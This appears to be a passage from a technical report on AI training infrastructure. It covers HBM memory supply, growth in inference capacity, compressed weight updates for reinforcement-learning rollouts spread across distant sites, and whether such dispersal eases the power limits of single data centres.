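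Ordinary DRAM can, however, store some of what HBM would otherwise hold. A server can move the caches of waiting agents there and fetch them back when needed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* finds that this works best when the server has roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much DRAM for caches as HBM. But the extra DRAM doesn't make up for having too little HBM. The H200 was competitive with newer chips on cost when it served few users at once, but it fell behind at high throughput because it lacked HBM. Ordinary DRAM is also in short supply, and it comes from the same three manufacturers as HBM.

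Better hardware and methods such as speculative decoding can generate more tokens with the same amount of memory. The supply of HBM therefore limits the number of chips much more strictly than the number of tokens.

### Bandwidth has grown faster than compute

The third premise, that output lags behind demand, seems at odds with the growth in total bandwidth, which is 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for arithmetic. Epoch AI gives a range of 4.0- to 4.5-fold for bandwidth growth to allow for the different versions of each chip. All AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of about 70 million TB per second. Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying each chip's bandwidth by its estimated sales, which was hardest for the H100 and H200 because Nvidia reports their sales together.

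Even if both trends continue, arithmetic may not become scarcer than bandwidth for years. In the example of Kimi's reasoning rollouts, moving the data for each additional rollout takes about 4.4 times as long as the arithmetic at real-world speeds. Bandwidth grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and arithmetic by 3.4, so bandwidth gains by a factor of about 1.2 a year and would take about eight years to close the gap. At the chips' advertised speeds, the gap is only twofold and would take about four years to close. A developer could close it much sooner by compressing its model's cache.

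Past growth may also be a poor guide to future growth because part of it came from AI chips taking a larger share of existing HBM output. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), AI chips used more than 90% of all HBM production in 2025, and the four big American designers took nearly all of it in the second half of the year. They had room to expand partly because export controls had closed the Chinese market. Their share can't rise much further, so future growth has to come from new factories, better yields and faster stacks.

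The strongest evidence against the pessimists is that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, bases this figure on an index that estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once, each with 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The index accounts for memory size, bandwidth, links between chips and support for low precision.

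The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that one GB300 does the work of eight H200s on this index. The GB300 has only twice the HBM of an H200, so the memory needed for a given amount of agentic work fell by about three-quarters in one generation, which makes a memory shortage much easier to manage.

However, the index measures potential, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. The improvement is also likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year before. If sales keep growing at that rate, annual growth in total capacity will fall towards 3.3-fold. The next gain per chip, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, is about 2.2-fold instead of 8-fold.

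All these rates are still well below the estimated tenfold growth in token demand, so the third premise probably holds for now. But demand also depends on price. If the price of HBM doubles, some uses of AI will stop being worthwhile, and others will move to smaller models.

### What else would have to be available

HBM probably limited AI chip production in late 2025, in the sense that more HBM would have meant more chips. TSMC's advanced packaging had been the bottleneck until early that year, but by the end of 2025 the four designers used only 80–85% of it. They used about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers and could outbid phone makers for more, but they couldn't easily get more HBM. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027, and reports that customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them. It also expects processor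 wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as chips like Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which would reduce the gain from additional HBM.

SK Hynix's date of 2030 is more doubtful. A company negotiating long-term contracts benefits if its customers expect a long shortage, and most of the plants in the table above open by 2028. Investors seem less sure than the company. In late October SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, even after a sharp rise on its record results, and Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending will slow. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity later.

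SK Hynix's spending suggests some caution. It plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and to return a total of 100 trillion won to its shareholders, much of it from a one-off investment gain. It evidently has the money to build faster. Construction time is part of why it doesn't, and the risk of a glut may be another reason, since the company will need buyers for many years of output from a factory that opens in 2030.

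Investors also worry about delays in building data centres. Chips generate no tokens until they have a building and a power connection. If enough chips are idle for lack of either, additional HBM will do little for rollouts or serving until more data centre capacity is ready.

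## How much data rollout sites must exchange

A lab that can't get enough chips or power at one site may be able to get them by using several. For RL, this helps only if the links between sites can carry the data that the trainer and the rollout machines must exchange.

### What travels, and how often

In ordinary pretraining, many copies of the model work in parallel on different parts of the text. Each copy calculates a gradient, which has one number per weight showing how to change it, and all the copies have to average their gradients before any of them can continue. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a figure of 128 GB for the gradients of a model with 32 billion weights, or 4 bytes per weight. At 4 bytes per weight, two sites training a model with a trillion weights would each have to send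 the other 4 TB of gradients at every update.

Two rollout sites have nothing to exchange with each other. Each receives new weights from the trainer now and then, and sends back text, scores and token probabilities. On a link of 10 Gbit/s, i.e. 1.25 GB per second, the transfers for a trillion-weight model take:

| Transfer | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 4 bytes per weight | 4 TB | 53 minutes |
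| All weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| All weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 minutes |
| A compressed update | 5 GB | 4 seconds |

Pretraining also exchanges data much more often. A run that makes 500,000 updates in 100 days (invented round numbers) makes one every 17 seconds, so two sites would need a link of about 1,850 Gbit/s to keep up. RL steps are far longer. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements for Kimi K2 in which a step took almost four hours, with 12,202 seconds, or 87% of that time, spent generating rollouts. Sending all the weights at 16 bits over a 10 Gbit/s link would add 27 minutes, or less if the rollout machines keep working with the old weights during the transfer. With rollouts this long, a lab could almost manage on such a link without compression. Compression matters more when steps are short or links are slow.

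The contrast is weaker for pretraining methods such as DiLoCo, in which each site makes many updates by itself before the sites combine their results. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) puts the reduction in communication at up to two orders of magnitude, which would bring the 1,850 Gbit/s down to about 19 at best. The paper adds that communication becomes the limit again as models grow.

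Rollout sites usually send little data back to the trainer. A thousand rollouts of 32,000 tokens, with 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability, come to 256 MB. The traffic can be much larger for models like Kimi, which pick a few blocks of weights, called experts, for each token in each layer. A tiny numerical difference can make the trainer pick different experts than the rollout machine did. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, therefore has its rollout machines return the whole list of choices, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). With 60 layers, 8 experts in each and 2 bytes per choice (plausible numbers for a model of this size), the list takes 960 bytes per token and 31 GB for the thousand rollouts, six times the compressed update in the table. Because the rollouts finish at different times, the traffic can be spread over the step. Sending 31 GB over a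 four-hour step needs only about 17 Mbit/s.

### Why updates compress

The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, while the rollout machines usually load a 16-bit version in the BF16 format. BF16 has only 8 significant binary digits, so near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.000122 apart.

RL changes the weights in very small steps. The usual optimizer, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, and Jiang, Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001. A step of that size changes the rounded value of a weight near 0.02 only if the precise value happens to lie within 0.000001 of a rounding boundary, which is true of about one such weight in 122, or 0.8%. In six open models, Jiang and colleagues found that between 0.6% and 1.2% of the weights changed per step. (A real model has weights of many sizes, so the close agreement is partly luck.)

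The other 99% of the changes add up in the trainer's precise copy of the weights. The rollout machines need a weight's new value only once it crosses a rounding boundary.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that the gradients themselves are dense, with about 99% of weights having a non-zero gradient at each step. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, likewise found that more than 99% of the 32-bit weights changed at each update of a model with 30 billion weights, but only 0.6% of the BF16 weights did. The share was 2.4% in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. The changes were scattered across the model. Only 5–6% of its tables of weights had no changes, so a lab can't save much data by skipping whole tables.

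It is convenient that RL needs such small steps anyway. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so a lab is unlikely to lose the compression by choosing a higher rate. But there are other ways to lose it:

- The explanation is for Adam. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have adopted another optimizer, Muon, for post-training, and Nan Jiang (2026), in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, a talk by an engineer at the cloud company Modal, lists whether Muon's updates are as sparse as an open question.
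- Some labs train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the rest of the model fixed. In *Train High, Ship Low*, about 61% of an adapter's weights changed at each update, and sending only the changes saved just 16% (*Train High, Ship Low* (2026)). This is a minor problem, because an adapter is small to begin with.
- Coarser formats hide more small steps, but in the 4-bit format NVFP4 a change in a shared scale alters every value that depends on it, which can undo some of that benefit.

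### Sending only the changes

SparseRL-Sync sends the position and the new value of each weight that changed. In the simplest version a position takes 4 bytes and a value 2, against 2 bytes for every weight in a full transfer, so:

reduction = 2 ÷ (share of weights that changed × bytes per changed weight)

With 0.62% of the weights changed and 6 bytes for each, the update is 54 times smaller than the full set of weights. Two lossless methods shrink it further. Storing the gap between changed positions, rather than each position, usually takes 2 bytes instead of 4, and ordinary data compression reduces each value to about 1.2 bytes. At 3.2 bytes per changed weight, the update is about 100 times smaller than the full set. For models from 8 billion to 671 billion weights, Hu, Zhao and colleagues report reductions of 32 to 54 times before these two methods are applied and 60 to 101 times after.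 A 100-fold reduction would shrink the 2 TB of a trillion-weight model to 20 GB, which takes 16 seconds to send over a 10 Gbit/s link.

They tested whether this affects training in two ways. At each synchronization during a test run, the rollout machines loaded the full weights and saved the result, then returned to the previous version and applied the sparse update. The two results matched bit for bit every time. They also trained the 30-billion-weight model for 500 steps with each method, and the average reward was 0.73810 with full updates and 0.73809 with sparse ones. The bit-for-bit comparison is the stronger test, because if the weights are identical, any difference in reward must come from something else, such as the randomness of the rollouts.

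The speed tests are less informative about links between sites, because even the slower network they used carried 22.7 GB per second from each machine, about 18 times as much as a 10 Gbit/s link. On 128 H100s, half for training and half for rollouts, sending a model with 106 billion weights took 45.6 seconds with the fast network switched off, and sending the sparse update took 2.26 seconds. The times for the 671-billion-weight model (nearly 5 minutes for the full model and about 10.5 seconds for the sparse update) are projections.

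Jiang, Li and colleagues did test a link between sites, with the trainer in one region of Amazon's cloud and the rollout machines in another. No machine got more than 5 Gbit/s across the gap:

| Model | Full weights | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| 120 billion weights | 12.5 minutes | 23 to 50 seconds |
| About a trillion weights | 87.5 minutes | 150 to 300 seconds |

These tests assumed that 3% or 5% of the weights change at each step. Fewer changed in observed training runs, so real updates should take less time. However, the trillion-weight model was a dummy, made by doubling the layers of a smaller one, and nobody has trained it. For a synchronous run like Kimi K2's, the faster transfer would make each step an estimated 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as it would be with all the weights sent over the same route.

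Unlike a full update, a sparse update works only on a machine that holds exactly the previous version, so a single missed or half-finished update would corrupt every later version. The trainer in NeMo-DCR therefore waits for every rollout machine to confirm an update before moving on. After a failure, it resends all the changed values in a form that is safe to apply twice. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training a 30-billion-weight model for 50 steps and killing a group of rollout processes mid-update every five steps. The average reward was the same as in undisturbed runs with full updates.

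Finding the changed weights also takes time, because the trainer has to compare every weight with its previous value. With 32 training chips, sending all the weights was faster once the link exceeded about 200 Gbit/s. Sparse updates are therefore mainly useful for connections between sites, and a lab with one well-connected cluster can do without them.

### INTELLECT-2

Companies and researchers who ran RL over long distances began by sending full weights. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on rollouts from volunteers' machines around the world. A trusted central cluster did the training. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 256 maths and coding problems, and the cluster made 8 small updates from these 4,096 rollouts before sending out new weights.

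The volunteers' machines downloaded the new weights, 62 GB in all, from a set of relay servers. The relays received the file in pieces so that a machine could start downloading before the relay had all of it. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbit/s.

In the run with shorter answers, enough verified rollouts had come back 22 minutes after the broadcast. The trainer also needed 22 minutes to process a batch. If it had waited for rollouts from the newest weights, it would have been idle for 36 of every 58 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues instead trained on rollouts from the weights of two steps earlier, so the trainer worked almost without a break while the next weights and rollouts were on their way. In the run with longer answers, the broadcast and rollouts together took 43 minutes and two training steps took 42, so a delay of two steps was only just enough. In a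 preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, delays of up to four steps gave the same reward curve as synchronous training.

A volunteer who gets paid per rollout could run a smaller model and keep the savings, a risk that a lab using its own chips doesn't face. To prevent this, each machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the finished text through the real model and compared fingerprints. This takes only prefill, so the validator could check a rollout up to 100 times faster than the volunteer's machine wrote it. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%.

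Other checks dealt with subtler ways to cheat:

- A machine could cut its answers short to save work. The validator accepted an ending only if the answer had reached the maximum length or the model gave the end marker a probability above 10%.
- It could write with a small model and use the big one only to produce the fingerprints. The big model would then find many of the tokens improbable, which shows up in the statistics.
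- It could pick easy problems. A formula based on the machine's address and the step number fixed which problems it had to do.

A machine that failed a check was removed from the run. A lab that rents chips from an established cloud company probably has little need for such checks, though they would also catch honest mistakes such as loading the wrong weights.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took about 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training. This ratio can't count only useful arithmetic. Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so the trainer would then have used only about one generated token in 14. The trainer did discard problems on which every attempt got the same score, but the ratio seems more likely to partly reflect the capacity of the chips used for generation and training. The researchers expect the ratio to rise as tasks get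 harder and fewer rollouts contain anything to learn from.

The finished model was only slightly better than its starting point, QwQ-32B, an open model that had already been through a lot of RL:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
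| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the logistics work, but only weak evidence that this kind of training can produce a much better model. Its scores on the training problems rose considerably, so the modest benchmark results may be due to the starting model and the choice of problems, but nobody ran the same training at a single site for comparison.

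### ECHO-2

*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also combines a central trainer with rollouts over wide-area networks, but mainly to save money. The trainer runs on data-centre chips and the rollouts run on RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. In the paper's price list, an RTX 5090 costs $0.35 an hour, compared with $3.06 for an A100, an older data-centre chip.

The user of ECHO-2 chooses the staleness limit, S. By default the trainer then publishes new weights every S − 1 updates. Within that period the rollout machines have to receive the weights and produce enough rollouts for all S − 1 updates. If one update takes T seconds and uses R rollouts, and a broadcast takes D seconds, the machines together must produce at least

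(S − 1) × R ÷ ((S − 1) × T − D) rollouts per second.

In the experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, an update took about 1,600 seconds and a broadcast about 1,400. If each update uses 2,000 rollouts, the trainer needs:

| Staleness limit | Rollouts per second |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| No limit, or instant broadcasts | 1.25 |

Raising the staleness limit from 3 to 6 cuts the number of rollout machines by about a third, because the trainer spreads the delay from a slow broadcast over more updates. Song and colleagues found that results stayed within roughly 5% of synchronous training for limits up to 6, but that training diverged at 11, so a lab can't make up for a slow link just by raising the limit.

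The broadcasts were slow because each rollout machine could receive only 100 Mbit/s. At that speed, the 16 GB of an 8-billion-weight model take 21 minutes to arrive. Sending the weights to each machine separately would have been even slower, because the machines would have had to share the trainer's connection of only a few hundred Mbit/s. ECHO-2 instead arranges the machines in chains, where each machine passes the pieces it receives to the next, so the broadcast time hardly grows with the number of machines. In one comparison with nine machines, the chains cut the broadcast time from 1,830 seconds to 1,437.

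ECHO-2 still sends the full weights and leaves sparse updates to future work. Sparse updates should combine well with ECHO-2's approach. An update 100 times smaller would reach a machine on a 100 Mbit/s connection in about 13 seconds.

For the 8-billion-weight model, ECHO-2 reached the same accuracy as training in a single data centre at 33–36% lower cost. The savings came from replacing half of the eight A100s with cheap graphics cards. With a staleness limit of 3, each step took about 8% longer than in the synchronous baseline.

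For a model with 32 billion weights, they compared it with Prime-RL, the software behind INTELLECT-2, and here the saving was only 4.6%:

| | Trainer | Rollouts | Cost of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-RL | 8 H100s | 10 H100s on a local network | $1,914 |
| ECHO-2 | 8 H100s | 76 RTX 5090s over a wide-area network | $1,826 |

At their prices, the 76 graphics cards cost $26.60 an hour and the 10 H100s cost $29. The whole saving comes from this difference, and it would vanish if an H100's rent fell from $2.90 an hour to $2.66. Song and colleagues note that they gave Prime-RL an ideal network, so the comparison puts ECHO-2 at a disadvantage. Even so, the reason to use remote rollouts at this size is that they make more chips usable, since they don't make training much cheaper.

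Consumer cards would be a poor choice for a trillion-weight model. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so at 4 bits the weights alone would fill 16 cards, which would have to exchange data for every token. Modal's Jiang calls the unit that can move a "rollout serving island", a group of chips with a fast network inside and only a slow connection to the outside.

### A commercial run in three regions

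Cursor trained Composer 2 in this way, starting from a much bigger model, Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Cursor continued the model's pretraining and then ran RL on coding tasks in which the model works as an agent with the same tools as in Cursor's product. The run used AI chips in three regions and CPUs in four, with the CPUs running the coding environments. Fireworks AI, an inference company, operated the clusters in the United States and Europe that generated the rollouts.

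At every step the trainer uploaded the changes in the weights to Amazon's cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new version. The clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the size of an update as "a handful of gigabytes", although Cursor trained all the weights rather than just an adapter. Cursor also writes that partial or complete outages of the inference and environment services during the run did not stop the training job.

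On Cursor's own benchmark of coding tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Some of that gain came from continued pretraining, and Cursor designed the benchmark. But the score also rose from 65.1 to 73.7 on a public test of software problems in several programming languages, though Kimi's score there comes from Cursor's own tests. Composer 2 is the best evidence so far that RL across regions works for a large model, since Cursor had a product to ship and no particular reason to complicate training unnecessarily. The main gap is that Cursor doesn't say how many chips it used, how long the run took, or how its speed would have compared at a single site.

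### How far this is from a frontier run

| System | Largest model | Chips | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Not stated | Public internet |
| ECHO-2 | 32 billion | 8 H100s and 76 RTX 5090s | Wide-area network |
| SparseRL-Sync | 106 billion (671 billion projected) | 128 H100s | Within one cluster |
| NeMo-DCR, speed tests | About a trillion, untrained | 32 GB300s and 64 H100s | Two cloud regions |
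| Composer 2 | About a trillion | Not stated | Three regions |

The stated chip counts are all 128 or lower, while xAI's cluster for Grok 4 had 200,000. Traffic should scale well because it depends on the number of sites rather than the number of chips, provided each site downloads an update once and shares it locally. If ten sites each download 20 GB from the trainer, the total is 200 GB, which takes under three minutes to send over one 10 Gbit/s link. Failures are harder to predict. With thousands of machines at many sites, some will always be down or behind, so NeMo-DCR's rule that every machine must confirm each update could become a problem.

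Tasks that take an agent several days are also untested. ECHO-2's main experiments capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and INTELLECT-2's longest target length was 10,000. Composer 2 trained on real agent tasks, but Cursor lists tasks that would take a person hours as work for future versions. Bandwidth probably won't be the obstacle to these longer tasks. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the BF16 weights stay the same even over eight updates, so a site that updates rarely can still catch up with a small file.

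A lab loses more work when a site fails during a long rollout. If a site fails on the third day of a task, the lab has to start the task again unless it has stored the text and a snapshot of the environment somewhere else. Cursor saves snapshots of its coding environments for this reason. To continue the task, a new site must also get the KV cache or rebuild it from the text.

The trainer is still hard to spread across sites because it has to combine gradients at every update, as in pretraining. For a trillion-weight model, those gradients total 4 TB. Assuming the trainer takes a fifth of the chips in a 100,000-chip run, 20,000 chips still need a fast network between them, which is more chips than Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1.

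Miahi and Belilovsky have tried to split the trainer too. Several trainers each make eight updates on their own, as in DiLoCo, and then exchange only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 weight. Each trainer saves its smaller changes for a later round. For a model with about 7 billion weights, this cut the data per round from 30.5 GB to 1.8 GB, and the model did as well on maths problems as one trained with ordinary DiLoCo. At the same ratio, a trillion-weight model would need about 230 GB per round, which would take three minutes to send on a 10 Gbit/s link. That would be practical for steps that last hours, if the method works on a model more than a hundred times larger.

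## Whether spreading rollouts over many sites removes the single-site power limit

At the end of November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI puts the capacity for its computing hardware at 1,246 MW. A developer that wants more power than one site can supply has to use several, and the claim that RL makes this easy has five premises:

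1. RL is a large part of a training run.
2. Rollouts take most of RL's chip-hours.
3. Rollouts need little communication.
4. A small site can hold a full copy of the model.
5. Small sites have chips and power to spare.

According to this argument, the power at one site no longer caps the run if all five premises are true. The third premise is the safest, since a compressed update for a trillion-weight model crosses an ordinary link in seconds or minutes. The others hold only partly. Even if all five hold, spreading rollouts over many sites only raises the cap, by a factor that depends on the first two premises, and does not remove it.

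### How large a run one site can anchor

Suppose RL takes 60% of a run's chip-hours and rollouts take 75% of RL's. Then 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of the run can go elsewhere, and the main site has to do the other 55%, i.e. pretraining and the trainer's work. If every chip-hour takes the same power, a 1 GW site can anchor a run of 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8 GW. In general:

size of run = power at the main site ÷ (1 − RL's share × rollouts' share of RL)

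For a 1 GW site, this gives:

| RL's share of the run | Rollouts are 50% of RL | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 GW | 1.08 GW | 1.10 GW |
| 30% | 1.18 GW | 1.29 GW | 1.37 GW |
| 60% | 1.43 GW | 1.82 GW | 2.17 GW |
| 90% | 1.82 GW | 3.08 GW | 5.26 GW |

Spreading rollouts over many sites does little to ease the single-site power limit unless RL is a large share of the run and rollouts are a large share of RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so moving the rollouts elsewhere would have allowed a run only about 3% larger. Grok 4 is at the other extreme, if its RL really matched its pretraining in FLOP. If chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training and 5% in generation, rollouts would take 53% of such a run's chip-hours, and a 1 GW site could support a run that draws 2.1 GW across all sites.

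Remote rollout sites can't shorten pretraining, which has to finish before RL starts. Take a run with the 60% and 75% shares that would last 100 days on the 1 GW site alone. Pretraining takes 40 of those days. RL takes another 15 days if the main site only trains, but rollouts then need 3 GW elsewhere. The run lasts 55 days, which gives the factor of 1.8. A lab with only 0.82 GW elsewhere has 1.82 GW in total, but its RL takes 33 days and the whole run takes 73, for a speed-up of 1.4.

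The lab can recover the difference by pretraining the next model while the current one goes through RL, or by using the remote sites to serve customers in the meantime. But if the longest rollouts take days, RL has a minimum duration that adding sites won't shorten.

### What small sites can supply

The fourth premise holds for almost any professional data centre. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of 72 Nvidia chips that draw about 140 kW and have over 14 TB of memory. One rack can hold a trillion-weight model, even at 16 bits per weight, with most of its memory free for KV caches. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* budgets nearly 200 kW for a similar rack, including cooling and other overheads. A 10 MW site could therefore run about 50 racks, each with its own copy of the model. Even a model with 72 trillion weights would fit in three racks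 at 4 bits per weight, with some room left for caches.

It is more doubtful that these sites have chips to spare. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used data centres with a capacity of 1.9 GW, and Anthropic used about 1.4 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. But other companies were using most of the rest, and by May 2026 the rental price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year. A lab can outbid those companies for chips, but spreading rollouts over more sites does not increase the total number available.

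Spreading rollouts over many sites does widen the choice of chips a lab can use. Jiang, whose employer sells scattered capacity of this kind, points out that RL in one cluster needs enough chips available at the same time, in one region, on a fast network. Rollouts don't have to run in one region or have a fast network between sites. But the chips found this way are seldom all of one type. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes pools whose chips differ in speed, memory bandwidth and cost, and says that how to assign rollouts to chips is unresolved. If the remote chips produce half as many tokens per watt, the 0.82 GW in the example becomes 1.64 GW.

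Spreading rollouts over many sites doesn't reduce the demand for power either, and may increase it somewhat. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes by default that a site's peak draw is 1.2 times the power of its computing hardware if one of the largest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. At those rates, moving rollouts from a large cloud company's site to another operator's would take 17% more power for the same chips.

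Still, power is easier to find in smaller amounts. Epoch AI looked for American gas plants with unused capacity and found none with more than 800 MW to spare, but 23 in the eastern half of the country with 300 to 800 MW each. It also cites a 2025 estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres that agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year. Operators of rollout sites should be able to accept such cuts fairly easily, because the other sites can keep running while one pauses. Requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, which is another reason to prefer sites below that size.

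### Pretraining can also use several campuses

The argument assumes that pretraining must run at one site, so only RL can escape the power limit. Epoch AI tested this by planning a 10 GW pretraining run near those 23 gas plants, with a 4,800 km ring of fibre linking the sites. The model has 72 trillion weights, uses 4 trillion of them per token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, so each can take at most 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days.

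The gradients that the sites combine after every batch total 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits) at 16 bits per weight. Links of 6 petabits per second would carry them in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal would take another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Even if no site could calculate during the exchange, the run would take at most five days longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The racks would cost about another $150 billion.

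The most doubtful assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published work. It is 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. With V3's batch size, there would be an update every 0.27 seconds, and a 0.21-second exchange between sites at each update could make the run almost 80% longer. There is also little public experience of training over long links. Epoch AI mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and says that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings.

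If Epoch AI is roughly right, both pretraining and rollouts can be spread over many sites, but rollouts are easier to spread. Links of 10 Gbit/s are enough for rollouts, while pretraining needs links about 600,000 times as fast. A company that can afford 10 GW of data centres can also afford those faster links, but it has to get permits for them in several states and can only use the sites they connect. For rollouts, it can rent chips in almost any region and use links that already exist.

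The two methods can also be combined. With the same shares as before, two linked 1 GW campuses could form the core of a 3.6 GW run.

### More copies of the weights

Each rollout site has to hold a runnable copy of the model's weights, so a thief who gets into any one site can take the whole model. If each site independently had a 1% chance of theft per year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about 10% with 10 sites and 40% with 50. A lab that rents scattered capacity also relies on guards and technicians it doesn't employ. Because real sites aren't equally secure, the least secure one may matter more than the number of sites.

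A lab can reduce the risk by limiting how much data a site may send out. Finished rollouts are usually tiny compared with the weights, so an attempt to send the weights out should be easy to notice. This works less well if the rollout machines also report which experts the model used, as Cursor's do, because a thief could then hide the weights in far more traffic. Limiting network traffic also doesn't stop someone from stealing the hardware. Nvidia sells a technology called Confidential Computing for this kind of problem. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* repeats the claim that it protects models while they run, but gives no test results.

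A lab that serves customers already has copies of its weights at many sites, so running rollouts at those sites adds less risk than using new ones. The main difference is that the lab would be sending out an unreleased model and updating it there until training ends.

Spreading training over many sites could also make it harder for governments to monitor. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about this overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, however the chips are arranged. The article adds that RL might make this less reassuring, since it doesn't need the huge facilities or large fibre projects that are easy to spot. Chip ownership would still be concentrated, however, so records of who buys and rents chips would become more useful than satellite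 pictures.

### What developers are building

Developers are still building very large campuses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had also passed 1 GW by November 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, and three others should reach 1.6 to 1.9 GW in the same year. (Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images and permits, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.)

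There are many smaller sites too. The 99 that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW for computing hardware. The five largest account for 28% of it, and the other 94 average 120 MW each. Google is the clearest example of a company with many sites. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list 17, of which 13 already had chips. None of those 13 had more than about 310,000 H100-equivalents, but together they had about 1.7 million, more than twice as many as the largest single site at the time. However, some of them are close together (Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs are in one metropolitan area), and Google also uses its data centres for much more than frontier models. Epoch AI also projects that one of the 17, Goodnight, will reach 2 million H100-equivalents in late 2027, so Google is not avoiding large campuses.

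Comparing training runs with the largest site, Colossus 2, gives some idea of how much the single-site limit matters. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At 30% of peak speed, they could do 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, between seven and eight times Grok 4's total. Training compute for frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. On that trend, a run about 16 months after Grok 4's launch would need six to nine times as much compute as Grok 4, enough to roughly fill Colossus 2 for 100 days. However, Anthropic and Cursor use part of the site, and nobody outside the labs knows whether training runs have stayed on trend.

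The gap may widen. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. If runs grow fourfold a year, the factor of 1.8 from dispersing rollouts would make up the difference for about three years. If they grow fivefold, it would do so for less than a year and a half.

The fact that companies build large campuses doesn't show that dispersing rollouts fails. A campus built for pretraining can also generate rollouts or serve customers, while scattered small sites can't easily do pretraining. Epoch AI similarly calls centralised sites more future-proof, because a new training method might need more communication. Companies seem willing to pay for that flexibility as long as they can find the power.

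Microsoft is doing both. Hess (2026), in *Microsoft's AI buildout*, reports 88 new data centres, and WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that the first Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin was complete by June. It is linked to a second Fairwater site in Atlanta. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft says the supply of land and power makes it necessary to spread the work over distant sites, and Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, says developers need to be able to train across several regions.

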